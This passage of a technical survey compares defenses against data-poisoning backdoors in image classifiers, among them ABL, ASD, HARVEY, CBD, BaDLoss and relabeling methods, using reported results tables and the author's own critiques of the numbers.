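Other researchers regard the seeds as a limitation. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* restricts its experiments to defenses that need no clean reference data, so it leaves out ASD. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, argue that privacy concerns and scarce data make clean seeds impractical, and they propose a defense that works without them. It splits the data both by loss statistics and by what the images show. The second split borrows from open-set recognition, the task of detecting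 inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The defense also uses the attacker's target label, which they consider easier to obtain than clean data. Like ASD, it tries to recover hard clean samples. Shen and colleagues report that it improves the average "defense effectiveness rating", a score that combines the drop in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy, by more than 20% over existing defenses.

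### An attack designed against the meta-split

An attacker who knows about ASD could try to make poisoned samples behave like hard clean ones. Gao and colleagues built such an attack by tuning the trigger to shrink the gap in loss reduction between poisoned and clean samples. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended model but 1.4% under ASD.

They explain that the attacker, who can only change the data, has to tune the trigger on its own model, and that the tuned trigger transferred poorly to the model the defender trained. Huang and colleagues gave a similar reason why the attack they designed against DBD failed. If this explanation is right, ASD withstood the attack because the attacker did not know the defender's model, and an attacker who could imitate the defender's training more closely might do better.

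The attacker also needs a trigger that is hard enough to learn that one epoch on all the labels barely lowers the loss, yet easy enough that the model learns it in the 30 epochs after the meta-split begins. Instead of optimizing a trigger to strike this balance, an attacker could try a range of ready-made triggers at low poisoning rates, which would not require transferring anything from one model to another. Alex and colleagues tested one such trigger, blended random noise, at a low poisoning rate and found that it was harder to learn than clean images, yet the attack almost always succeeded. They trained from scratch and compared average losses, so their result does not show that the noise would pass the meta-split.

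## Reference models and loss trajectories

ASD's last stage depends on a temporary copy of the model learning the backdoor within one epoch. Several other defenses instead train a separate reference model to learn the backdoor. Because nobody will deploy this model, the defender can let it learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible, which makes its losses on poisoned and clean samples easier to tell apart. Another approach trains a single ordinary network and records every sample's loss after each epoch, so the defender does not have to pick the right epoch or know in advance whether poisoned samples will have low or high loss.

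### Learning the backdoor on purpose

The feedback loop that can let a backdoor into DBD is useful in a reference model. HARVEY, the defense that *Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes, creates this loop deliberately. Training on suspected samples strengthens the reference model's response to the trigger, which makes the next selection of suspected samples more accurate. The method needs no trusted images. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows.

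1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs. The half of the training set with the lowest loss becomes the suspect pool, and the other half becomes the clean pool.
2. Discard that network and start a new one, the reference model. Train it for ten epochs on the suspect pool, with local gradient ascent to limit how closely it fits the clean images there. Then spend one epoch raising its loss on images in the clean pool whose labels it predicts correctly.
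3. Compute the reference model's loss on every training image, using the reversed term of symmetric cross-entropy, which ranges from 0 to C. Images below C/2 form the new suspect pool, and the rest form the new clean pool.
4. Continue with the same reference model for 20 rounds in total. After the first round, it trains only on the half of the suspect pool with the lowest loss, plus enough low-loss images to keep at least 1% of every class.
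5. Split the final suspect pool again, this time with the reference model as it was after the first round. Images with a high loss go back to the clean pool.
6. Discard the remaining suspects and train the final model normally on the clean pool for 100 epochs.

The first step relies on a weaker form of the fast-fitting assumption than ABL does. If all 5,000 poisoned images are in the low-loss half, they make up only 20% of it, so later rounds have to raise that share. In a test with Blend, the split was stable from about the tenth round.

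At this threshold, an image is suspect if the reference model gives its label a probability above 0.5. The paper lists a threshold of 4.6052, but C/2 would be 5.76 for the setting printed next to it. The plotted losses end below 10, so the experiments probably used C = 9.21.

The second split corrects a side effect of the loop. Suppose the target class is "airplane". In the later rounds, most of the images in the reference model's training set carry that label, so the model predicts "airplane" too readily. Genuine airplanes then have a low loss and stay in the suspect pool. A final model trained without them would recognize airplanes poorly. The second split therefore uses the first-round model, which has trained on a more varied half of the dataset and whose losses still separate genuine airplanes from poisoned images. When *Two Sides of the Same Coin* used the ninth-round model instead,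 clean accuracy fell.

Skipping the step that unlearns the clean pool lowered clean accuracy under WaNet from 93.6% to 80.9% and raised the attack's success rate from 1.2% to 8.1%. The reference model had kept too many ordinary features, so its losses separated poisoned from clean images less well.

The paper also credits the reversed term with much of the method's success. A version that split by ordinary cross-entropy at a threshold of 5.0 reached only 84.1% clean accuracy under WaNet. But this comparison mostly tests the threshold, since both losses rank the images in the same order. A cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a label probability of 0.7%, so the defense would flag any clean image whose label probability was higher. A threshold of 0.69 would have given the same split as C/2.

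### How well HARVEY separates the samples

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The label-consistent attack poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the training set, and the other attacks poisoned 10%.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Attack success after defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 55.7% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 99.8% | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Blend | 100% | 69.8% | 0.6% |
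| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 60.7% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 67.6% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 67.4% | 1.2% |

HARVEY's average recall is 99.7% and its average precision is 66.0%. Under WaNet, it missed 73 of the 5,000 poisoned images and discarded about 2,400 clean ones. Under BadNets, it missed none and discarded about 4,000 clean ones, or 9% of the clean images. Progressive isolation wrongly flagged far fewer, although mostly at a 5% poisoning rate. Despite these discards, HARVEY's clean accuracy stayed within one point of the undefended model's for all six attacks.

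The 73 missed images were too few to make WaNet work, but they could have been enough for a stronger attack such as Trojan.

HARVEY also worked with WideResNet-16-1, the small network from the ABL experiments, where the highest attack success rate was 1.8% and recall again averaged 99.7%. DBD's clean accuracy with this network averaged only 69%. HARVEY's results support the paper's main argument that learning a backdoor is easier than learning the clean classes, so even a small network can make a good reference model. On Tiny-ImageNet, where DBD failed against every attack, no attack succeeded against HARVEY more than 0.5% of the time.

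The whole defense took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, less than twice as long as normal training. The 20 rounds took 0.43 hours and the final training took 0.42.

Further experiments varied the conditions:

- **Poisoning rate.** At 20%, four attacks succeeded at most 1.6% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to between 89.6% and 92.1%. The paper reports that the defense also works at rates below 10%.
- **Clean data.** When nobody had poisoned the training set, HARVEY lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 93.8%. The largest loss in five combinations of network and dataset was 1.3 points.
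- **Settings.** The strength of the unlearning step is 0.01 by default. At 0.015 or more, either clean accuracy fell or the split became unreliable.
- **An attacker who knows the defense.** This attacker fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean airplane photograph. The network learns the copies very quickly, so HARVEY may isolate them instead of the poisoned images. The attacks still succeeded at most 2.6% of the time.

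The last test is mild because it makes clean images look poisoned but doesn't make poisoned images look clean. An attacker could instead use a trigger that the network learns slowly, as it did with Alex and colleagues' blended noise at a 1% poisoning rate. If most of the poisoned images still had a high loss after 20 epochs, they would start in the clean pool. HARVEY would then unlearn them along with the clean images, and each round would make the reference model less sensitive to the trigger.

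### Reference models that learn only part of the task

*Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, causality-inspired backdoor defense (CBD). CBD trains a first network for only a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor better than the clean classes. It then trains a second network on the whole training set, penalizes it for depending on the same information as the first, and gives less weight to samples that the first network fits well. CBD does not require identifying which samples are poisoned, and only the second network is deployed.

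CBD depends on when the first network stops training. If it stops too early, it has not learned the backdoor, and the second network can learn it. If it stops too late, it has also learned ordinary features, and the penalty keeps the second network from using them. Zhang and colleagues chose the best of three, five and eight epochs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* also tried different lengths and kept the run with the highest clean accuracy, but the results still depended heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the Blend attack succeeded against CBD 85% of the time with WideResNet-16-1 and 6% with ResNet-18, while the input-aware attack succeeded 1% of the time with WideResNet-16-1 and 69% with ResNet-18. The paper attributes CBD's failures on GTSRB to traffic signs being easy to learn, which leaves too little contrast between a backdoored model and a clean one.

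Confusion training uses trusted data to keep the reference model from relying on ordinary features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards a Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. The defender trains a network on the untrusted dataset and a small set of trusted clean images with random labels. One trusted image of a ship might be labeled "frog" and another "dog", so a ship's features no longer reliably predict any label. None of these images contains the trigger, so the random labels do not disturb its link to the target class. Samples whose labels the network can still predict are therefore likely to be poisoned.

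HARVEY's unlearning step has a similar purpose, but the images it unlearns come from the untrusted dataset and may include poisoned ones. Confusion training avoids this risk but requires trusted data. Both methods fail if the network doesn't learn the trigger. Removing the ordinary features should help the network learn a faint trigger, because it then has fewer other ways to lower its loss.

### A side branch that absorbs the backdoor

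*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026) puts the reference model inside the network, as a shallow side branch that runs from the input image straight to the final classifier. In WideResNet-16-1, the branch has only two convolutional layers. After training, the defender removes the branch and keeps the main network. The method does not isolate samples, but it depends on the same tendency as HARVEY. When both were trained together with equal weight, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network in the early epochs under all five attacks tested.

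The side branch also picks up some easy clean images, and the main network would never learn them if the side branch kept answering for it. The method therefore weights the two branches separately for each image, according to their entropy, which is high when a branch spreads its probability over many classes. The main branch's weight is

E_main / (E_main + E_side).

If the side branch is confident (entropy 0.1) and the main branch is not (entropy 0.9), the main branch gets 90% of the weight. Fixed weights worked less well against BadNets. Equal weights stopped the attack, but clean accuracy was only 82.2%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a clean accuracy of 88.7%, but the attack succeeded 92% of the time.

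On its own, the entropy rule would also push the main branch to learn the poisoned images, because the side branch is confident about those too. Four additional loss terms prevent this. Two push the branches toward different features and different predictions for each image. The remaining two use the average features of each class from the previous epoch. One keeps the side branch consistent with what it learned earlier, and the other pushes each branch away from what the opposite branch has learned. If the side branch labels a dog image containing the trigger "airplane", the main branch has to predict something else. The push toward different predictions also applies to clean images, where it eventually makes the side branch wrong, and its clean accuracy falls to about 10%.

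With all four terms, the average attack success rate over five attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.5%, compared with 90.8% without them. Leaving out any one of them let WaNet and the input-aware attack succeed at least 65% of the time. These two attacks' triggers are harder to learn, so the side branch takes longer to capture them, and the main network has the capacity to learn them in the meantime. According to the paper, triggers with more complex content could defeat the side branch.

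The side branch lowers accuracy only slightly when the data is clean. Accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 90.4%, compared with 84.5% for CBD and 86.0% for ASD in the same experiment. The paper compares the method with ten other defenses, but not with HARVEY.

### Comparing whole loss curves

All of these methods need some model to learn the backdoor sooner or better than the clean task. BaDLoss, from Alex and colleagues, assumes only that the loss on a poisoned sample changes unusually during training, falling either faster or more slowly than normal.

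The defender needs a small set of trusted examples, 250 in the experiments, and includes them in the training set. A network trains for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and after each epoch the defender records the loss of every sample. This gives each sample a curve of up to 30 values. BaDLoss compares the curve with those of the trusted examples and uses the 50 nearest ones. The anomaly score of sample i is

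Σ ln(‖sᵢ − s_g‖ + 10⁻⁸), summed over the 50 nearest trusted examples g,

where s is a list of losses and ‖sᵢ − s_g‖ is the ordinary distance between two such lists. The defender discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

The following invented curves, with only three epochs, show what this can detect. The trusted example has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6.

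| Sample | Losses | Distance from the trusted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 1.8, 1.3, 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Poisoned, learned quickly | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.73 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 2.6, 2.9, 2.4 | 2.55 |
| Poisoned, slow at first and then fast | 2.6, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Hard clean image | 2.6, 2.5, 2.0 | 2.00 |

A defense that checks the loss only after the second epoch would not detect anything unusual about the fourth sample. Alex and colleagues saw this pattern with Narcissus, whose poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones until about epoch 10 and a lower loss afterward. They describe ABL's filter as a special case of BaDLoss that uses a single point on the loss curve.

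The hard clean image is further from the trusted curve than two of the poisoned ones. Including hard images in the trusted set helps only partly, because the score compares each image with 50 neighbors from the 250 trusted examples. If 2% of clean images are hard in this way, the trusted set contains about five of them, and the other 45 neighbors have quite different curves. A clean image therefore looks normal only if roughly a fifth of the trusted examples resemble it.

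The whole method would take about as much compute as one normal training run. Alex and colleagues estimate that computing losses without updating the network takes about a third as much compute as training, so the 30 detection epochs would take about as much as 40 ordinary ones. Retraining for 100 epochs on 60% of the data takes as much as 60 epochs on all of it. For ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million images, the recorded losses take up only 72 megabytes.

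### Several attacks at once

Almost all tests of backdoor defenses use one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for data from the internet, where several attackers may be active and a single attacker may try several triggers. They poison CIFAR-10 with seven attacks at once, each on different images. The poisoning rates they list add up to about 6% of the training set, although they give the total as about 8%.

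An undefended ResNet-50 learned all seven backdoors to some degree, with an average success rate of 81%, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. Attacks can also be more effective in combination. On GTSRB, a one-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside five other attacks.

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by average attack success rate, with all attacks present. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images.

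| Defense | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% / 81.1% | 97.1% / 89.2% | 90.9% / 72.8% |
| ABL, modified | 90.7% / 63.9% | 97.1% / 86.2% | 88.1% / 32.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 90.8% / 46.4% | 96.6% / 80.8% | 89.2% / 30.6% |
| CBD | 70.8% / 15.1% | 72.0% / 9.7% | 58.7% / 25.5% |
| BaDLoss | 88.4% / 8.0% | 94.8% / 10.3% | 85.6% / 19.2% |

BaDLoss is the only defense in the table that greatly reduced attack success on all three datasets without ruining the model. Alex and colleagues also report a second result for the same CIFAR-10 setting, in which the average attack success rate was 11.4% instead of 8.0%. Almost all of the difference comes from the blended random noise attack, which succeeded 29.7% of the time in the second result and 6.2% in the first. On ImageNet-1K, where five attacks together poisoned only 0.28% of the images, BaDLoss lowered average attack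 success from 88.6% to 15.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%.

ABL's poor result comes from a test of how it finds poisoned samples, not of the complete defense. Alex and colleagues found its unlearning step unstable, so they instead discarded the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrained. They suggest that the attack with the lowest losses may fill the isolated set, so that the other attacks go unnoticed. That could easily happen at ABL's usual isolation rate of 1%, or 500 images, which is just enough for one of these attacks. But 15% of CIFAR-10 is 7,500 images, more than all the poisoned images together.

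The modified ABL did no better against single attacks, which succeeded 81.3% of the time on average with it and 79.2% without any defense. Its failure is therefore due more to how slowly the network learned these triggers than to how many there were. The results for spectral signatures are better evidence that simultaneous attacks are harder to stop. With that defense, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.7% for single attacks to 46.4% for all seven together.

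Alex and colleagues did not test HARVEY. A mixture of fast and slow triggers could be difficult for it, because the fast ones would enter the suspect pool and the slow ones might enter the clean pool. The reference model would then learn some of the backdoors and unlearn the others.

BaDLoss also leaves some attacks partly effective. The sinusoidal stripe attack still succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.4% without a defense. On Imagenette, the patch attack succeeded 35.6% of the time, and Alex and colleagues suspect that loss curves are noisier on such a small dataset. The simultaneous attacks also caused sudden jumps in the training loss, so BaDLoss ignores any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average.

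An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could optimize a trigger so that the loss curves of poisoned images resemble those of clean images. Alex and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker would have to train many models to evaluate each change to the trigger. They did not test the attack. Adjusting the poisoning rate of an existing trigger would take less computation.

### The cost of discarding 40%

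Discarding 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set removes 20,000 images. At most about 4,000 of them can be poisoned, so at least about 16,000 are clean, which is over a third of all the clean images. Alex and colleagues varied the percentage discarded with all seven attacks present.

| Share discarded | Average attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 60.2% | 91.0% |
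| 30% | 33.3% | 89.9% |
| 40% | 11.4% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 85.8% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 80.3% |

Discarding 10% of the images had no effect on the attacks, although with a perfect ranking it would have removed every poisoned image. Thousands of clean images must therefore have had more unusual loss curves than most of the poisoned ones. The loss curve is a fairly weak signal here, and BaDLoss succeeds by discarding a very large part of the data.

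Alex and colleagues chose 40% based on attack success on CIFAR-10, then used it unchanged on the other datasets. A real defender cannot measure attack success, so Alex and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable clean accuracy and discarding as much data as it allows. This limits the loss of clean accuracy but does not show whether the defense has worked. It also wastes the most data when there is little or no poison. Against single attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDLoss reduced the average success rate to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%.

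BaDLoss discards a larger share of clean images from rare classes than from common ones. On GTSRB, which has many more images of some signs than of others, it discarded 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest tenth of the classes and 25.5% in the largest tenth when all attacks were present. The small classes average 140 images, so about 66 would remain. For a system that has to recognize every sign, losing these images could matter more than the 2.3-point drop in overall accuracy.

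The choice of trusted examples probably contributes to this. A random draw of 250 from GTSRB would contain about one image from a class with 140 images, so images in that class would have almost no trusted loss curves from the same class nearby. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number from each class, but on a dataset with 1,000 classes, 250 examples are too few to include one from every class.

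Checking 250 CIFAR-10 images is still little work, though ASD needs only 100. BaDLoss should tolerate mistakes in the trusted set better than ASD, which failed against Blend with four poisoned seeds. In BaDLoss, four poisoned examples would be at most four of the 50 neighbors that determine a score, and the trusted set does not grow.

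## What is done with the flagged samples

A defender can unlearn the flagged samples, relabel them, keep the images without their labels, or discard them. The choice determines how many poisoned samples the defender has to find and how much harm a wrongly flagged clean image does. BaDLoss discards 40% of CIFAR-10 to stop most backdoors, while ABL, which treats flagged samples differently, flags only 1% and can still stop many of them.

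### How unlearning works in ABL

Once ABL has isolated the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, it later trains the network to minimize

(mean loss on the rest of the training set) − (mean loss on the isolated set).

The first term of the objective trains the model on the remaining samples as usual. The second has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on the isolated samples. Li and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.0001 for this stage, a thousandth of the starting rate.

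Training on CIFAR-10 runs for 100 epochs. The first 20 isolate the suspected samples. The next 60 are ordinary training on the whole dataset, which restores the clean accuracy that local gradient ascent held back. The last 20 unlearn the isolated samples. The middle stage includes every poisoned image, so by epoch 80 the network should have a working backdoor that the last stage must remove.

Unlearning 500 images can undo a backdoor planted with 5,000, because all 5,000 share one trigger and one target class. The network fits them all by linking the trigger to the target. When training raises the loss on 500 of them, the changes specific to individual photographs largely cancel out, while the changes that weaken this link add up. This also weakens the backdoor for the other 4,500 poisoned images and for any triggered image at test time.

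Those 4,500 images still carry the target label and reinforce its link to the trigger, but the formula gives them little weight. It averages over the 500 isolated images and the 49,500 others separately, so each isolated image has 99 times the weight of any other. If the network is equally confident on all triggered images, the isolated ones weaken the link 49,500/4,500 = 11 times as strongly as the others reinforce it.

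Unlearning can also work without images from the poisoned set. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used 500 clean images and Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger from a trained model. Unlearning the reconstructed triggers reduced the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 0.1% and that of Blend to 1.2%. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes gradient ascent as a common way to remove backdoors from language models too.

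### Results of the complete defense

Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. On GTSRB it fell from 99.4% to 7.3% across five attacks, and on the ImageNet subset it fell from 99.6% to 6.0% across four.

Three attacks kept a success rate above 10% on CIFAR-10: Blend at 16.2%, the input-aware attack at 18.5%, and the composite attack at 29.8%. The composite attack uses a mixture of ordinary image features as its trigger, so it may be hard to unlearn the trigger without also unlearning normal content. The input-aware attack gives every image its own trigger, so the isolated images probably have less in common. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend's trigger merges with the background and resembles natural patterns. They suspect the same of SIG's stripes, but ABL reduced SIG's success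 rate to 0.1% on CIFAR-10, so a faint pattern across the whole image is not enough to explain the failure on Blend.

Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.8% with ABL and 83.6% without a defense. This comparison favors ABL because its middle stage used data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, while the undefended networks trained without it.

Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate while keeping the isolation rate at 1%. The second column below uses the weight calculation above, assuming every isolated image is poisoned. The other columns give attack success rates after the defense.

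| Poisoning rate | Strength of unlearning relative to relearning | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

Unlearning works less well as the remaining poisoned images carry more weight, although the BadNets attack hardly recovers. A 70% poisoned dataset is artificial, and Li and colleagues say nobody should train on one.

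### The same suspects under different treatments

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, isolated suspect samples with ABL's method, and then compared other ways of using them. The table shows the remaining attack success rate at two isolation rates.

| Treatment | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the suspects and fine-tune the backdoored network on the rest | 99.1% | 100% |
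| Give each suspect a random label | 75.1% | 99.9% |
| Shuffle the labels among the suspects | 30.2% | 100% |
| Relabel the suspects with a model trained on the rest | 21.3% | 100% |
| Discard the suspects and retrain from scratch | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlearn the suspects (ABL) | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With 1% of the training images isolated, 4,500 poisoned images keep their target labels, and every treatment except unlearning leaves the backdoor intact. Relabeling fails because the model that supplies the new labels has also learned the backdoor from those 4,500 images, so it again labels a dog image containing the trigger as "airplane". Shuffling the labels fails because ABL's 500 isolated images were all poisoned in this test and therefore all had the same label.

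With 20% isolated, the 10,000 flagged images could include all 5,000 poisoned ones. Retraining on the rest still left an attack success rate of 11.2%, so some poisoned images probably escaped. There cannot have been many, because Turner and colleagues found BadNets very effective with about 75 poisoned images. Fine-tuning gives a different result because the network already has the backdoor. The fine-tuning data contains few triggered images, so almost nothing in it contradicts the link between the trigger and the target label.

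The share of isolated poisoned images that get the target label back does not explain every row. Random labelling gives it back to only about a tenth of them and shuffling to about half, yet random labelling worked much worse. ABL's success rate and clean accuracy are each the same at both isolation rates, to two decimal places, so both columns probably show its standard 1% run.

### Relabeling with a second backdoor

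Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, made relabeling work when many poisoned images remain. Their defense plants a second, harmless backdoor (a "non-adversarial backdoor") that overrides the attacker's.

1. Flag 5% of the training set, for example with local gradient ascent.
2. Estimate the true class of each flagged image. A classifier trained on a small verified dataset can do this, or the defender can compare the image's self-supervised features with the average features of each class.
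3. If the estimate differs from the given label, replace the label and add a "stamp", a black square of two by two pixels in the upper left corner.
4. Train a network normally on the result.
5. Add the stamp to every image that the finished network has to classify.

If the trigger is a patch and the target class is "airplane", the network trains on many images of dogs, cats and ships that have the patch and the label "airplane". It also trains on others that have both the patch and the stamp, with their correct labels. It learns to predict "airplane" when the patch is present, unless the stamp is there too. On images without the patch, the stamp should have little effect.

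On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average success rate over five attacks was 0.5% with this method and 2.7% with ABL. Clean accuracy averaged 92.4%, compared with 90.0% for ABL and 94.0% without a defense. In the main comparison, the new labels appear to come from a classifier trained on verified data, which would give this method 2,500 trusted images that ABL does not have.

The defense needs to flag a larger share of the poisoned images than ABL does. The table shows attack success for BadNets when Liu and colleagues varied both rates, using a detector based on activations instead of loss.

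| Poisoning rate | 1% flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 62.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 78.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Flagging a tenth of the poisoned images was not enough at a 10% poisoning rate, but flagging a quarter was enough at 20%. The stamped images have no extra weight in training, so there must be enough of them for the model to learn the exception. Wrongly flagged images do moderate harm. When 1% of the data was poisoned and 10% was flagged, at least nine tenths of the flagged images were clean, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.6% to 91.2%.

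The attacker's backdoor remains in the network, and anyone who uses the model without the stamp is exposed to it. The network can also give a wrong answer when the backdoor is overridden. On average, it assigned 73% of triggered test images to their true class, compared with 87% for ABL, because some of the new labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore add a test that classifies each image with and without the stamp and rejects it if the answers differ. The test rejected 94% of triggered images and 3% of clean ones.

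Relabeling the flagged samples can break a clean-label attack only if some of the new labels are wrong, because the poisoned images already have the right labels.

### Keeping the images without their labels

DBD and ASD keep suspected images in training but replace their labels with the network's own predictions. Clean images flagged by mistake can then still help the network learn their class, and images that contain the trigger can help it learn to ignore the trigger.

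A network with a partial backdoor can predict "airplane" for a dog image that contains the trigger, and training on that prediction strengthens the backdoor. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to prevent this. The "Victim" trains only on the suspect images and learns the backdoor thoroughly. The "Beneficiary", which the defender will deploy, trains on the other images for 100 epochs and then on all images for another 100.

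The method flags samples for which the Victim's predictions have low entropy, rather than low loss, so it does not use the given labels to select them. In practice the two signals are related, since both depend on the network learning the trigger early.

When the Beneficiary predicts a label for a suspect, the method subtracts the probability that the Victim gives to the same class. The following numbers are invented, and "airplane" is the target class.

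| Image | Beneficiary's prediction | Victim's probability for that class | Weight left on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered dog, misclassified | airplane | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Triggered dog, classified correctly | dog | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Clean ship | ship | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The wrong label has almost no effect on training, while the two correct labels keep nearly all of their influence. If the Victim has also learned to recognize clean ships, their labels lose weight too, and the method loses some information.

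The Beneficiary also trains on images altered by AttentionMix, which finds the region a network responds to most strongly and blends it with the same region of another image. In a poisoned image, this region often contains the trigger. Zhu and colleagues measured attack success on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, as they added the parts of the defense one at a time.

| Defense | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware |
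|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Leave out the suspects | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Add AttentionMix | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% |
| Add the suspects without their labels | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% |
| Subtract the Victim's predictions for suspects | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Subtract them for all images | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Discarding the flagged images failed against three of the four attacks because the filter missed too many poisoned images. Returning the flagged images to training without their labels reduced WaNet's success rate from 25.2% to 1.2%, which discarding them could not have done. It also raised clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. BadNets' success rate rose slightly, which is consistent with the danger described above, but the subtraction mostly reversed this increase.

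### Discarding

When flagged samples are discarded, the filter needs higher recall as the poisoning rate rises. If 50 poisoned images are enough for an attack to work, the filter has to catch more than 90% of 500 poisoned images, but more than 99% of 5,000. At its average recall of 99.7% on CIFAR-10, HARVEY would miss about 15 of 5,000.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion without using loss to find the samples. They manipulated 1% of the training data and assumed the developer knew only a random subset of the manipulated samples. Retraining without the known samples failed to remove the effects of the manipulation, even when the developer knew 80% of them. On CIFAR-10, that would leave 100 of 500 poisoned images in the training set.

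They also tested selective synaptic dampening, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the known samples. It removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known, but significantly reduced overall accuracy. It failed completely when the manipulation was swapping labels between two classes. Samples with swapped labels have no trigger in common, so this failure supports the explanation that unlearning a few poisoned images can work because they share a trigger.

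If the filter is good enough, discarding the flagged samples is hard to improve on. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* replaced HARVEY's final training with MixMatch, which kept the flagged samples in training without their labels. Across four attacks, attack success rates fell from 0.6–1.2% to 0.1–0.5%. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points under Blend and fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points under the other three. The final training took six times as long. Removing labels helped Zhu and colleagues much more because their filter missed more poisoned images.

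### The cost of flagging clean images

Discarding a clean image removes one training example, and HARVEY lost little accuracy despite discarding thousands of clean images. Unlearning a clean image is worse because it pushes the network away from a correct answer. In ABL's formula, 100 clean images in the isolated set have as much weight as 9,900 ordinary ones.

Four groups reran ABL on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and all found that accuracy clearly fell. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in the attacks shown, and the others poisoned 10%. Each accuracy is an average over all the attacks that group tested.

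| Rerun | Clean accuracy without a defense | Clean accuracy with ABL | Blend success | Input-aware success | WaNet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 94.2% | 88.7% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 94.0% | 90.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | 93.7% | 88.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 55.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.7% | 87.3% | 31.5% | 94.2% | 19.9% |

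The accuracy losses range from 4.0 to 7.4 points, but the attack success rates vary far more. Gao and colleagues and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* searched for the best γ for each attack, and Liu and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage to improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues followed the original settings, which is closer to what a defender who doesn't know the trigger could do, and found the worst results for Blend and the input-aware attack.

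Tuning did not prevent failures on other datasets. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the Blend attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time on GTSRB with ResNet-18 and almost 100% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. The WaNet attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on GTSRB.

If nobody has poisoned the data, every isolated image is a false positive. Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell only slightly in this case, from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, from 97.9% to 96.4% on GTSRB and from 89.9% to 88.3% on the ImageNet subset. The very low learning rate may have limited the drop.

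ABL did much worse in a later test. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) argues that the accuracy lost on a poisoned model does not show what a defense does to a healthy one. The paper therefore also tests each defense in BackdoorBench on a "twin", a network trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. With BadNets as the attack, seven of the eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.1 and 5.7 points, while ABL ruined the twin. Across a wider set of attacks, ABL ruined 41 of 50 twins.

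The two tests used different networks and code versions, so they do not show which detail caused the collapse. One possible cause is that the easiest clean images come mostly from one or two classes. These images would then share ordinary features, as poisoned images share a trigger, and unlearning them would damage those whole classes.

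## Very low poisoning rates and cover samples

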